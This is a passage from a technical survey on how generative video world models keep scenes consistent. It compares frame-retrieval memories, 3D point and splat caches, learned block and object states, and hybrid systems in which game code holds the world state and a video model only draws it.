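A quick way to estimate this overlap is to scatter points through the new volume and count how many fall inside the old one. With 1,000 points, a frame that faced the door a minute ago might contain 820, for a score of 0.82. A frame from further down the corridor might contain 300 (0.3), and a frame from the last second, when the player was looking the other way, might contain none (0). An ordinary two-second window would contain only frames that score 0.

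The program places the best-scoring frames in the context window, together with the most recent frames and the noise for the new chunk. In the earlier door example, the context window now includes an oak door, so the probability of sampling oak again rises from 0.7 to nearly 1. Once the chunk is finished, the program stores its frames and poses for later use.

The score depends only on the cameras and ignores walls, so a frame from the next room can score highly if its camera pointed at the shared wall, even though it shows a different room. The method also assumes that the generated video follows the player's inputs accurately. If the player turns 90 degrees but the picture turns only 80, the program stores the frame under the wrong pose and may later retrieve it for the wrong view.

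### Matrix-Game 3.0

*Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system fast enough for interactive play. The five-billion-parameter model generates up to 40 frames per second at 720p. Its window holds five retrieved latent frames, four recent ones and ten new ones. The first latent frame of the session can also stay in the window as a fixed reference for the general style.

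The team tried two other designs first. One searched the history for chunks that resembled the one being generated. This was unreliable in the early denoising steps because the new chunk is still mostly noise. The other chose frames by camera pose but fed them through a separate branch of the network, which learned slowly and improved results only a little. The final design processes the retrieved, recent and new frames together in the same attention layers.

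To place each retrieved frame in space and time, the network also receives the camera's position relative to the new view and the frame's original number in the sequence. The usual encoding of frame numbers repeats at regular intervals, so a very old frame can look recent. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving different parts of the network slightly different periods. They also intended this change to make the model less likely to copy old frames too literally.

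During play, the model generates the stored frames itself, so they contain its errors. Training therefore applies the error recycling described earlier to retrieved frames as well as recent ones.

The team tested the memory by sending the camera along a path and then back the same way. In the published pictures, the arrangement of objects, the patterns on façades and even fine textures reappear on the way back. However, the team reports no score for these trips and no comparison with the memory removed. Its only numerical ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, measures speed.

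| Configuration | Frames per second |
|---|---|
| Complete system | about 40 |
| Without 8-bit compression of the network | 27.4 |
| Without the smaller decoder | 25.8 |
| Without retrieval on the GPU | 6.6 |

Searching the memory was the most serious bottleneck. The slow version calculates the exact overlap of the viewing volumes on a CPU, and the number of stored frames to check grows throughout the session. The fast version estimates the overlap by counting points on a GPU. The full system still needs eight GPUs for the network and a ninth to decode the video.

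The SceneMemBench results reported earlier partly make up for the missing comparison. Given the whole history, Matrix-Game 3 scored highest of the six models, and its score dropped the most when it had only the last two seconds. So the older frames help it redraw a place, though the result still differs from the original.

### AlayaWorld

AlayaWorld accounts for walls by estimating the distance of every pixel in each stored frame. It generates video at 24 frames per second in chunks of four latent frames, and stores each generated frame with its camera pose and a depth map of these distances.

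For a new view, AlayaWorld retrieves up to ten earlier frames. It first picks the frame that covers the most of the view, then each time the frame that adds the most new area. Parts hidden behind a nearer object do not count. Suppose frame A covers the left 60 per cent of the view, frame B the left 55 per cent, and frame C the right 30 per cent. AlayaWorld picks A and then C, which together cover 90 per cent. Ranking by overlap alone would select A and B, which together cover only 60 per cent because B shows nothing that A doesn't.

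Next, the program moves each pixel *u* of an old frame *j* to its place in the new view *i*:

*u*′ = *π*ᵢ(*π*ⱼ⁻¹(*u*, *D*ⱼ(*u*)))

*D*ⱼ(*u*) is the pixel's estimated distance. The inner operation uses it to find the corresponding point in space, and the outer one projects that point onto the new camera's picture. The program combines the results into a patchwork image of what the player should see and a mask marking any areas that no earlier frame showed. The network uses the patchwork as a guide except in the masked areas, where it has to generate new content.

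After generating the chunk, the program estimates its depth and adds it to the store. The store keeps growing, but the network's work per chunk stays constant because the retrieved frames and the recent history have fixed limits. The method comes close to building a 3D model of the scene, but it keeps separate pictures and combines them again for every view.

Alaya Lab reports the best overall result on iWorld-Bench, which includes a memory test. It also acknowledges that its model captures objects' states and cause and effect only through their visible consequences, which leaves out facts such as whether a closed door is locked.

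### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind has published much less about how its Genie models keep a place the same. In their announcement of Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that its worlds remained largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. These are separate claims, because a world can look stable for three minutes even if the model can no longer use anything from the first two.

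One demonstration shows a generated Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, and the trees beside it stay the same although they leave the picture in between. According to heise.de's *Genie 3: Google's "world model" builds interactive environments*, another demonstration video shows a character painting a wall, turning away and looking back to find the paint where she left it. The paint is stronger evidence of memory than the trees because she applied it during the session, so the model could not have learned its position from training videos.

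Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency an emergent capability. They contrast Genie 3, which creates its worlds frame by frame, with methods that need an explicit 3D representation of the scene. For every frame, the model has to take into account a growing history and use the relevant part when the player returns somewhere. "Emergent" describes the ability's origin without explaining how it works. Google DeepMind has not released the details of the design, so outsiders can't tell whether it relies on a long context window, compression or something else, or predict when it will fail.

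The published time spans are easy to confuse, partly because some refer to the length of a session and others to the quality of what happens in it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge for a two-minute limit on coherent video from Genie 4. Google DeepMind's page gives around a minute of continuous interaction. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports longer sessions for Genie 3.

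| Model | Date | Published span |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Largely consistent for several minutes; visual memory of up to one minute |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie | November 2026 | Sessions of three minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026, press | Coherent scenes for up to two minutes |
| Genie 4 | Google DeepMind's page | Around a minute of continuous interaction |

If Genie 3's memory is still limited to one minute, the new three-minute sessions are long enough for players to reach that limit. Genie 4 sessions may be too short to test anything beyond a minute.

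Genie 4 also uses Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models do the complex reasoning that helps keep it coherent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one of these other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the generated frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened. If a stove catches fire, for instance, it could plan for smoke, then sprinklers, and then people reacting to them.

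A guide of this kind could also keep written notes. A note that the door is locked would take up almost no space, so the guide could keep it indefinitely. Google DeepMind describes the guide as interpreting prompts and planning events, but does not say that it keeps notes. Notes would help only if the video model's output matched them.

Popular AI collected comments from the discussion site Hacker News in which viewers of the launch videos reported changes that should not have happened. One viewer noticed a second castle appearing during a flight on a dragon, another a castle tower that changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a third a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet. These are informal observations of a few clips, and nobody has checked them systematically. In the published prompt, the driver has no helmet, so if the third report is right, the model departed from its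 written instructions.

Google DeepMind warns that objects and visual details can drift, and that repeated complex edits to the world make this more noticeable. The company also notes that it shortened the demonstration sequences, so the clips show what Genie 4 can do but not how often it fails.

### When the stored picture is out of date

A memory of earlier frames can restore a scene that is out of date. For example, a player might see a tower from both sides, demolish it while standing in front of it, and then walk round to the back. The only stored frames from behind still show the tower. A program that selects frames only by their overlap with the new view retrieves these because they overlap most, and the tower may well reappear.

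Preferring newer frames wouldn't fully solve this, since no newer frame shows the back. AlayaWorld's way of combining pictures could even make the problem worse, because where stored frames show different surfaces at the same pixel, the program keeps the nearest one. If an old frame shows the tower and a newer one shows the hills behind it, the program keeps the tower because it is nearer. The guide image would then show a tower, though the network might still leave it out because the recent frames show rubble.

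The drift that Google DeepMind reports after repeated edits might have a similar cause, since each edit makes some of the earlier frames wrong. The company doesn't explain the drift, so this is only a guess.

The problem also affects things that change without the player's involvement. The belief state described earlier, which gives the probability of each possible world state, needs updating even when nothing new is visible:

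*b*ₜ₊₁(*s*′) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) · *b*ₜ(*s*)

Here *b*ₜ(*s*) is the probability of state *s* at time *t*, *p*(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that it changes to *s*′ in the next moment, and the sum runs over all states *s*. Redrawing a stored picture unchanged amounts to assuming that nothing has changed, which is reasonable for a stone wall but less so for a guard. If a guard has a one per cent chance of leaving his post each second and doesn't come back, there is only a 55 per cent chance that he is still there after a minute, but a memory that always restores the picture puts him there every time.

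A memory can record changes as well as the original scene. AlayaWorld adds every new chunk to its store, so the rubble enters the memory as soon as the player has seen it. Matrix-Game 3.0 gives its network each frame's original number, and WorldMem gives its network each frame's timestamp, so both networks could learn to give recent frames more weight than old ones. This should work when the old and new frames show the same side of the tower. To show the back correctly, the network must also infer that the tower in the old frame is the one that fell.

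Other designs, such as ActWorld and Hybrid Memory, aim to update the memory while things are out of view. In Hybrid Memory, the background should come back as it was, but a moving subject, such as a person who walks out of the picture, should reappear further along its path. This addresses a weakness of stored frames, which can bring people back frozen in their old positions.

Continuing a movement is the easiest kind of update, however, because the last visible frames show its direction and speed. They do not show whether the guard will turn round or unlock a door on the way. The model would have to determine such events by chance or by the rules of the game and then keep the result, but a memory made of frames has no obvious way to store that result until the player sees it.

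### What a save file would have to contain

A conventional save file stores the values of the game's variables. A save file for a generated session must store more kinds of data, and which kinds it needs depends on how closely the resumed session should match one that was never interrupted.

| Saved item | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The recent frames, or the KV cache | The picture or its motion jumps when play resumes |
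| The stored older frames with their camera poses | Places outside the current view change |
| The current camera pose | The program retrieves frames of the wrong place |
| The prompt, later edits and any plan by a guiding model | Later events may contradict earlier instructions |
| The state of the random generator | The world continues differently, though perhaps just as plausibly |
| The versions of the model and its software | An exact continuation is no longer guaranteed |
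| Facts that no frame shows | A locked door may open |

A developer investigating a fault would need the random number generator's state, but most players would not, because they couldn't know how an unexplored corridor would have looked without the break.

The stored older frames could become the largest item. An uncompressed 720p picture takes about 2.8 megabytes, and a depth map with four bytes per pixel takes another 3.7. If a program like AlayaWorld's kept both for all 1,440 frames of a minute, it would need about 9.3 gigabytes. It could store far less data by compressing the pictures or keeping only a selection. Matrix-Game 3.0 retrieves latent frames, which are much smaller than finished pictures.

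Retrieval can simplify another part of the save. AlayaWorld builds its context for each chunk from stored frames and a few recent ones, so a program that saved those frames could rebuild the context. Models that carry a KV cache from chunk to chunk need that cache for an exact restore. In Lin's experiment, the cache was 1.67 gigabytes.

Lin's exact restores show that a session can be saved, but no public service appears to offer players a save that includes the memory of earlier places. The Project Genie features that Google describes are mostly for starting new worlds. Users can view other people's creations in a gallery and remix them, according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*. Google's *Project Genie* explains that a remix builds on the existing world's prompt. A prompt for a castle with an oak door can produce another such castle, but it doesn't include what the first player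 did there.

AlternativeTo lists "world chaining" among the new features for Genie 3 without explaining it. The name suggests that one session might begin where another ends. The simplest way to do that would be to start the new session from the last frame of the old one. The player would see the same view, but everything behind the camera could change.

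## Can a stored 3D model of the scene hold the world in place?

AlayaWorld stores a depth map with each picture so that it can redraw a place from a new angle. Other designs keep a 3D model of the scene and render it from the camera's position, much as a conventional game engine does. The 3D model works best for walls and other things that never change. When something does change, the program has to distinguish the change from an error in its own estimates.

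### From a picture to points in space

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GEN3C*, describe the basic procedure. A network first estimates the distance *D* of every pixel. If a pixel lies *u* places to the right of the picture's centre, the matching point in space lies

*X* = *u*·*D* / *f*

to the right of the camera's line of sight, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The same calculation gives the point's height. Repeating it for every pixel produces a cloud of coloured points, called a 3D cache. If the camera then moves a distance *b* to the right, the point appears at

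*u*′ = *f*·(*X* − *b*) / *D*

Suppose a door handle is four metres away and 100 pixels right of centre, and *f* is 500. Then *X* is 0.8 metres. After the player steps one metre to the right, the program draws the handle 25 pixels left of centre.

As in AlayaWorld, the video model uses the resulting rough picture as a guide and fills in the areas where no point landed. The program then aligns the new frames with the existing points and adds them to the cache. The filled areas still depend on random noise, so a second run can put a different room behind the door.

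An error in the estimated depth puts the point in the wrong place. If the network estimates that the handle is 4.4 metres away, *X* becomes 0.88 and the handle appears 14 pixels left of centre instead of 25. If the player had not moved, it would have appeared at 100 pixels in both cases. Depth errors are therefore hard to see from the original position but become visible when the player moves sideways. An error of one degree in the camera's direction also shifts a point ten metres away by 17 centimetres.

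Ren and colleagues tested the effect of depth errors by adding random noise to the depth estimates. With noise of 3 per cent of the scene's depth range, the match with the real view fell from 24.1 to 22.4 decibels, and with 30 per cent it fell to 18.5. They consider this reasonably robust. However, random errors partly cancel, whereas a network that places every wall slightly too far away makes the same mistake in every frame. *ENGRAM* (2026) lists such systematic bias as a remaining limitation of a later 3D memory, because misplaced observations also distort what the program reads back from it.

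When two views conflict, GEN3C keeps a separate point cloud for each and has the video model combine them. This scored 24.1 decibels, compared with 21.8 for merging the clouds first.

A program can also store a surface as surfels or Gaussian splats instead of points. A surfel is a small disc with a position, a radius and a facing direction. In *Mem-World* (2026), each surfel also stores a list of the earlier frames that showed it, so the program can use geometry to decide which frames to retrieve. A Gaussian splat is a soft, semi-transparent blob with its own position, shape and colour. Many overlapping splats can look photographic and are quick to draw.

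### Leaving out whatever moves

A person who walks through several frames would leave a trail of copies in a simple point cloud. Wu and colleagues avoid this in the spatial memory that they built for a video model by storing only the static parts of a scene. They divide space into small cubes and give each one a value *d* in every frame, positive in front of the nearest surface and negative just behind it. The program keeps a running average *D* (here a cube's value, not a pixel's distance) with weight *W*:

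*D*′ = (*W*·*D* + *w*·*d*) / (*W* + *w*)

The weight *w* of a new frame is usually 1. Suppose a cube has the value −0.5 for ten frames while a passer-by is there, then 1 for the next 40 frames. Its average is then 0.7, which means empty space, so the passer-by is no longer in the model. But averaging also delays the model's response to real changes. If a cube in a door has the value −0.5 for 200 frames and the player then smashes the door, the cube's average stays negative until another 100 frames have shown the gap. Wu and colleagues therefore also give the video model the most recent frames, which show movement, and a few older ones for detail.

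In their own test of returning to an earlier view, the memory scored 19.1 decibels, compared with 12.2 for the best of three other methods. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) later ran a harder comparison in *L3G-World*. Each model generated a 481-frame trip from one picture, with the second half returning along the same path. For two collections of real scenes, the table gives the similarity between outward and return frames in decibels (higher is better), followed by a measure of visible difference (lower is better).

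| Model | What it stores | DL3DV | RealEstate10K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Earlier frames | 12.3 / 0.540 | 18.0 / 0.437 |
| Wu and colleagues | Static points and some frames | 12.5 / 0.637 | 13.8 / 0.577 |
| GEN3C | Points | 13.5 / 0.474 | 16.6 / 0.358 |
| Lyra 2.0 | Points | 13.6 / 0.493 | 17.3 / 0.313 |
| L3G-World | Gaussian splats | 16.0 / 0.366 | 18.4 / 0.269 |

Storing geometry doesn't guarantee a good result. Matrix-Game 3.0, which retrieves old frames, had a higher decibel score on RealEstate10K than three of the four 3D memories. However, its picture quality was by far the worst in the table, which may have helped its score, since two degraded pictures can match each other well. The test probably also penalizes depth errors too lightly, because the camera goes back through the positions where they arose.

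L3G-World adds splats only where its memory has gaps or reproduces the new frame badly. It needed about 33,000 splats for a DL3DV scene, compared with 8.8 million for NeoVerse, an earlier splat-based model. With so few splats, its fast version can generate nine frames per second on one data-centre GPU, though its DL3DV score drops to 14.6 decibels. GEN3C, by comparison, took about 30 seconds to generate 14 frames.

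### Was it an error or a change?

L3G-World also corrects existing splats when new frames don't match them. Turning this feature off raised the average error in camera direction from 5.2 to 7.9 degrees. *AgiWorld* (2026) instead treats whatever it showed first as correct, because a generated world has no true version to check against. New video can add points to the world, but the program rejects any that contradict earlier ones.

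The memory should keep the old version if a wall has drifted ten centimetres, but accept the new one if the player has demolished the wall. In both cases it receives the same kind of evidence, a picture that doesn't match the stored model. *Eidetic Code World Model* (2026) describes a compromise that replaces a weakly supported part of the memory only if several new views support the replacement more strongly. This should reduce errors, but the memory would be especially likely to keep a well-observed wall after the player has demolished it.

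The problem is easier if the program knows which object a stored surface belongs to. Shin and colleagues attach the model's stored keys and values to the surface of a 3D mesh. In one test, a crate moves while it is off camera. The crate's appearance can move with the crate because it is attached to the surface. Of the methods they compared, theirs was the most consistent on moved objects, but another part of the system has to move the mesh.

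### PERSIST: a 3D state that changes by itself

PERSIST replaces the record of what the camera has seen with a prediction of what is there now. Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixel Histories*, trained it on 460 hours of Luanti, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft. Its world state is a cube of 48 × 48 × 48 blocks around the player, and each block has a type, such as stone, water or air. To generate a frame, the system

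1. predicts the new blocks from recent blocks, pictures and inputs, using a diffusion model;
2. predicts the camera's position and direction;
3. projects the blocks onto the screen, keeping a list of those behind each point in order of distance;
4. generates the picture with a second diffusion model, which adds textures, lighting and effects.

In PERSIST, the blocks keep changing out of view. In one example, a cave fills with water behind the player, and the water later flows onto the player from above. The model could not have taken that event from an earlier frame. But both the blocks and the picture start from random noise, and any surroundings not shown in the first picture differ from run to run. PERSIST is therefore no more deterministic than an ordinary video model.

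Garcin and colleagues compared it with Oasis, which uses only recent frames, and WorldMem, which also retrieves older ones. In the test runs, the player kept returning to earlier places. Twenty-eight participants rated the videos from 1 to 5. The distance from real gameplay video is a statistical measure, and lower is better.

| Model | Distance from real video | 3D consistency | Consistency over time | Overall |
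|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 706 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| WorldMem | 596 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| PERSIST, small | 209 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| PERSIST, large | 181 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| PERSIST, large, given the true starting blocks | 116 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The improvement is large, but the models did not all run in the same game. Oasis and WorldMem ran in Minecraft, the game they were trained on, so some of the difference may come from the training data. Even the best version scored only 3.0, and participants consistently preferred recordings of the real game.

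A run of 2,000 frames, or 83 seconds, shows how the 3D state helps and where it fails. After 54 seconds, the ground began to turn yellow, but the picture soon recovered because the stored blocks had not changed. At 28 seconds, however, a tree trunk had disappeared from the blocks themselves, so the second model drew the foliage hanging in the air. Such glitches became more frequent as the run went on.

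PERSIST also discards everything outside its cube, so walking far enough away from a house erases it. Garcin and colleagues suggest adding a permanent store of 3D regions. Training also requires the true blocks for every frame, which a game engine can supply but ordinary video cannot.

### PlayGen2: a map and a list of objects

*PlayGen2* describes a system that keeps a 3D map of small cells, each marked solid, empty or unknown, and a table of objects with their class, position, size and velocity. At every step, a network of 41 million parameters reads the region around the player, fills in unknown cells, adds newly discovered objects, and then predicts how the player and the other objects move. The program projects the result into two images, one of distances and one of object classes. A small diffusion model uses these images and the last four frames to draw what the player sees.

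Generated pictures never feed back into the map or the table, so an error in a picture can't corrupt the stored world. The movement predictions also use no random noise, so the same start and inputs should produce the same positions on the same hardware, even if the pictures differ. PlayGen2 is therefore much closer to a conventional engine than PERSIST is, although a neural network still replaces the game's rules.

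The researchers trained PlayGen2 on about 500 hours of play on one map of Freedoom, a free game built on the DOOM engine. They tested it on that map and seven unfamiliar ones, in 256 runs of ten simulated minutes each, and compared its pictures with those of PlayGen, an earlier model that works from video alone. After one minute, PlayGen's pictures were slightly closer to the real game, with a visible difference of 0.38 compared with 0.41 for PlayGen2. After five minutes, PlayGen's difference had risen to 0.69, while PlayGen2's was 0.42. Part of PlayGen's decline came from the player ending up somewhere else on the map, but a measure that doesn't compare matching frames also showed its video deteriorating badly.

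A stable state can still be wrong. After ten minutes, between 5.2 and 6.8 per cent of the player's collisions and landings had ended with more than half of the body inside a solid object. Conventional engines have code to prevent this, which the researchers deliberately left out. In a separate test, a monster reached a motionless player within 200 steps, or 17 simulated seconds, in 55 per cent of trials. Monsters can approach while the player looks elsewhere, but only within the region that the network reads. Outside that region, they stay frozen until the player returns.

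The system runs on a laptop at 160 × 120 pixels. Its fastest reported setting produces nine game steps per second, while the game it imitates needs 11.7, so a minute of game time takes about 78 seconds. With the eight denoising steps used to measure picture quality, the same minute takes at least 98 seconds.

PlayGen2 can write only to unknown cells, so its map does not drift the way PERSIST's blocks do, but its stored geometry also never changes. If the map contains a closed door as solid cells, the published design seems to have no way to open it.

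### Worlds generated once and then fixed

Some systems avoid drift by finishing the scene before anyone enters it. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes a model that turns text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout into a world that users can edit, extend and export as splats or meshes. *HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes a similar system that takes about ten minutes to build a world. World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* advertised "no time limits, no morphing, no inconsistency".

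For the scenery, that claim is plausible. Let *s* be the finished file and *c* the position and direction of the camera. The picture is then

*o* = *g*(*s*, *c*)

Nothing the player does changes *s*, and no rendered image feeds back into it. Entering the same prompt again might produce a different world, but the saved scene file always contains the same one. A developer can inspect the whole scene before releasing it, and a saved game needs to record only the camera's position. Marble can also export what *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* calls collider meshes, simplified shapes that let a physics engine stop the player at a wall.

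The drawback is that nothing in the file moves or responds. *WorldSculpt* (2026) points out that splat worlds from Marble and HY-World 2.0 don't separate the scene into editable objects, so a door is part of the same cloud of blobs as the wall. WorldSculpt can turn a Marble world into separate meshes, which a developer could import into a conventional engine and connect to code. Living things are a bigger problem. *From Video to Digital Twin* (2026) reconstructed rooms from a filmed tour, but its software first masked out the people because the method assumes that nothing moves between frames.

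### Are worlds made frame by frame more dynamic?

When Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, they argued that worlds created frame by frame are more dynamic than worlds that depend on an explicit 3D representation. This is clearly true when the 3D representation is a fixed asset, since Genie 3 can respond to a new event halfway through a session, while a Marble world stays exactly as it was. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that explicit 3D memories in general preserve geometry better than frame memories but are harder to update.

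The argument is weaker against PERSIST and PlayGen2, which appeared later and whose 3D states do change. PERSIST's flooded cave, for example, is a change that a model with only a few recent frames would probably have missed. But both systems can represent only a narrow range of things. PERSIST is limited to the block types of one game, and PlayGen2 to a short list of object classes. If a stove catches fire in Genie 4, the model only has to draw the flames. In PlayGen2, the fire would need an entry in the table, and the training data would need to show how fires spread. An explicit state can therefore change, but only in ways that its designers or its training data allow.

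World Labs has tried both approaches. Its earlier model, RTFM, generated each frame from previous frames without explicit geometry, while Atlas can also export its worlds as points or splats (Rubloff, *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*). World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says the new model will power future versions of Marble, so the fixed file is likely to remain part of the product.

### What geometry leaves out

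The locked door shows how differently these designs treat the same object.

| Design | Shape on return | Material on return | Can the door open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D cache, as in GEN3C | Kept, apart from depth errors | Kept as the colour of the points | The video model can draw it open, but the old points may close it again |
| PERSIST | Kept near the player, but can drift | Kept if the block type records it | Yes, if the model has learned how |
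| PlayGen2 | Kept | Not recorded | Apparently not, once it is part of the map |
| Fixed asset | Identical | Identical | Only after a developer separates it and adds code |

None of the columns covers the lock, which doesn't show up in points, splats or solid cells any more than it does in stored frames. The same is true of whether the player bought or stole a sword, or whether an innkeeper has already handed out a quest. More accurate depth estimates would not help, because these facts are not geometric. PERSIST could record a lock if the game used a separate block type for locked doors, but its network would still only predict the type of each block, and could change that type by mistake.

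An explicit state at least provides a place to store such facts. PlayGen2's object table has no entry for health, so the researchers added an ordinary rule in code that reduced the player's health after damage, triggered death and displayed the result over the generated picture. They did this without retraining the networks.

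## What happens when ordinary code keeps the world state and the video model only draws it?

PlayGen2 used ordinary code to add a health rule to a learned world. Several systems from the second half of 2026 go further and move all the rules and the whole world state into code, so the video model only draws the result. A locked door then stays locked for as long as it would in a conventional game, but the picture is less certain to match the state in the code.

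### The division of labour

In each turn of the loop, code first updates the world state, as in a conventional engine. More code then converts the state into a guide for the video model, and the model draws the picture:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*k*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁)

*o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *H*ₜ, *k*ₜ₊₁)

The guide *k* can be a very plain render of the scene (called a proxy), a text description, or both. A cottage might be a grey box in the proxy and "a cottage with a thatched roof and a red door" in the text.

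The sign ~ now appears only in the last line, so the model's random noise affects how the world looks but not what happens in it. The player's input *a* is missing from that line because the model receives only the result of the key press. *Zing-1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such system, defines the approach by these two features. Every change of state must come from running a command under the rules, and the video model must receive the outcome instead of the command.

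The Zing team also tested whether their engine, which advances in fixed steps of a sixtieth of a second, gives repeatable results. They applied the same inputs to a walking figure and a vehicle for half a second, one second and two seconds, five times each. The distances and directions of movement matched except for rounding. The tests did not use the video model, so they show only that the world state is deterministic, not the picture drawn from it.

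*Magpie* (2026) describes a similarly strict division. Its game engine sends the video model only an untextured view of the scene and the camera's position. The model uses the position only to find earlier frames of the same place. PixVerse, a company that develops video models, describes a looser division. Its engine stores goals, resources and winning conditions as numbers and rules, and AI agents pass the current state to the video model. The video model relies on earlier frames to maintain the visual world, so a corridor could change while the score stayed correct. PixVerse has not yet published measurements.

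### The locked door

The table shows what happens to the locked door from the first section in a pure video model with a two-second context window and in a system that keeps its state in code.

| Moment | Pure video model | Code and video model |
|---|---|---|
| The player tries the door | The model draws it staying shut or opening, whichever it happens to sample | The code finds that the door is locked and the player has no key, so the door in the proxy doesn't move |
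| The player searches other rooms for half a minute | The frames of the attempt drop out of the window | The variable for the lock keeps its value |
| The player picks up the key | The key exists while recent frames show it | The code adds the key to the inventory |
| The player returns | The model draws a new door, perhaps of steel | The proxy shows a door of the same size in the same place, but its material may change |
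| The player tries again | The door opens or stays shut by chance | The rule unlocks the door, the proxy shows it opening, and the model draws the details |

A save file also becomes simple again, because it can store the lock and the inventory as variables. The file would still need a reference picture or some earlier frames for the model to draw the same oak door after a restart.

Deciding the outcome in code doesn't guarantee that the model will draw it. *State World Models* tested this with 50 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair start from the same picture and action but differ in a fact the picture doesn't show. Under one rule, for example, a magically sealed door opens if a flame is red and stays shut if it is blue.

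The researchers first put the hidden fact and the rule into the prompts of 11 video models. The best two got both endings right in 32 per cent of pairs. One of those two, MiniMax-H3, reached 64 per cent when the prompt also spelled out the required ending. The full system, in which code works out the ending and writes a more detailed instruction, reached 92 per cent with MiniMax-H3.

On its own, MiniMax-H3 often showed the forbidden ending at some point in the clip as well as the right one. When a clip counted as correct only if the forbidden ending never appeared, MiniMax-H3 got 4 per cent of pairs right even with the ending in the prompt, while the full system got 90 per cent right. How the code passes its result to the video model therefore matters a great deal. The full system still failed the easier test on four of the 50 pairs, although the code had chosen the right ending every time.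 Each clip lasted only a few seconds and covered a single action, so a longer game would offer many more chances for such a failure.

### Matrix-Game 4.0

Matrix-Game 4.0, which the AI company Skywork released in October 2026, runs in real time. Its engine keeps the state, applies the rules and draws the proxy. In the proxy, the sky is black and the ground is a grey checkerboard. Buildings are flat-coloured boxes and prisms, trees are cylinders with spheres, and people are made of blocks. Every shape has a black outline but no texture or shadow.

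The proxy shows where things are, and a caption adds what they are and their condition. Every object has a number that points to a written description. The program gets a list of visible objects from the engine, reads their current state and fills in a template, without using a language model. During a drive, parked cars drop out of the caption as the player passes them, and a pedestrian's entry changes from standing to approaching.

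The network receives the proxy alongside the noisy latent frame, so every patch of noise comes with the matching patch of the scene. It also receives the recent frames, the caption, the first frame and up to three earlier frames of the same place. Each chunk takes one or two denoising steps. The recent frames still contain the model's errors, but each new chunk comes with a fresh proxy that contains none of them. In the earlier bound on drift, this should reduce *L*, the share of an old error that carries forward, at least for the layout of the scene.

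A player can also ask for new rules from a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits the game's code. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations, the agent added health, limited ammunition and a breakable shield to a shooting game. It also gave a driving game a time trial with penalties for collisions, and then a chase in which the player must stay close to a target vehicle for five seconds.

Their roadmap extends this to places that nobody has designed. If a player opens a door with nothing behind it, the agent could invent a storage room with a locked chest and register it in the engine, which would keep the chest's state from then on. The agent could also choose the contents before the player opens the chest, which a pure video model can't reliably do.

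To learn to turn proxies into detailed pictures, the video model needs examples of the same events in both styles. Zhang and colleagues recorded a castle, a desert, a canyon for air combat and a large city in Unreal Engine 5. They captured each clip once as a proxy and once in full detail, with the same camera movement, so the two versions match pixel by pixel. The training set contains 1,712 hours of these pairs. In the last stage of training, the model also learns from its own rollouts of up to 20 seconds, an approach similar to the methods against drift described earlier.

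The complete system runs at 480p and 60 frames per second on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. It takes 112 milliseconds from key press to display. Magpie, which uses a data-centre GPU, takes about 1.55 seconds, even though it can generate around 32 frames per second. The survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high frame rate doesn't guarantee a quick response. Magpie works in chunks of 20 frames, and its engine alone needs 0.83 seconds to prepare each chunk.

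The 112-millisecond delay is for the version of Matrix-Game 4.0 with one denoising step, which can generate 83 frames per second. The published sample videos use two steps, which reduces the speed to 57, just below the game's 60. Zhang and colleagues give no delay for the two-step version, but it may be much longer, because the one-step version had a long delay when it ran at a similar speed during development. When one improvement raised that speed from 57.7 to 65.8 frames per second, the delay fell from 367 to 121 milliseconds, probably because proxies no longer had to queue for a model slower than the game.

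They also report no score for how faithfully the pictures follow the proxy. Their evidence is three 40-second runs, from the castle, desert and city games, with pictures from four moments in each. Buildings, trees and vehicles appear where the proxy puts them, and the player's character keeps its appearance. The proxies came from recordings the team kept out of training, but they showed the same kinds of scene as the training recordings. These runs show that the model can follow a proxy for 40 seconds, but not how often it misplaces objects.

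These systems should be easier to score than a pure video model, because the engine contains the correct layout. Fan and colleagues cite SolarRenderer, whose developers compare edges and the paths of individual points in the finished video with those in the structural input.

### Programmable World Model and Oneira

Two other systems store less geometry and leave more to the video model.

| | Matrix-Game 4.0 | Programmable World Model | Oneira |
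|---|---|---|---|
| What the code stores | Simplified 3D shapes, health, inventory and quest progress | A 3D box for each object, with its identity, health, allegiance and other facts | The walkable ground and, for each object, a name, a 3D box, whether it is present and one of three conditions |
| What updates the state | Game code, which a coding agent can edit | An engine running rules that a coding agent wrote | An engine with fixed rules, after a coding agent has planned each action |
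| What guides the picture | Proxy and caption | Maps that show which object each box is, what kind it is and which way it moves | A video of coloured boxes, and captions |
| How new objects enter | Through the game code | Through the program | Image-recognition models find them in the starting picture and later in the generated video |

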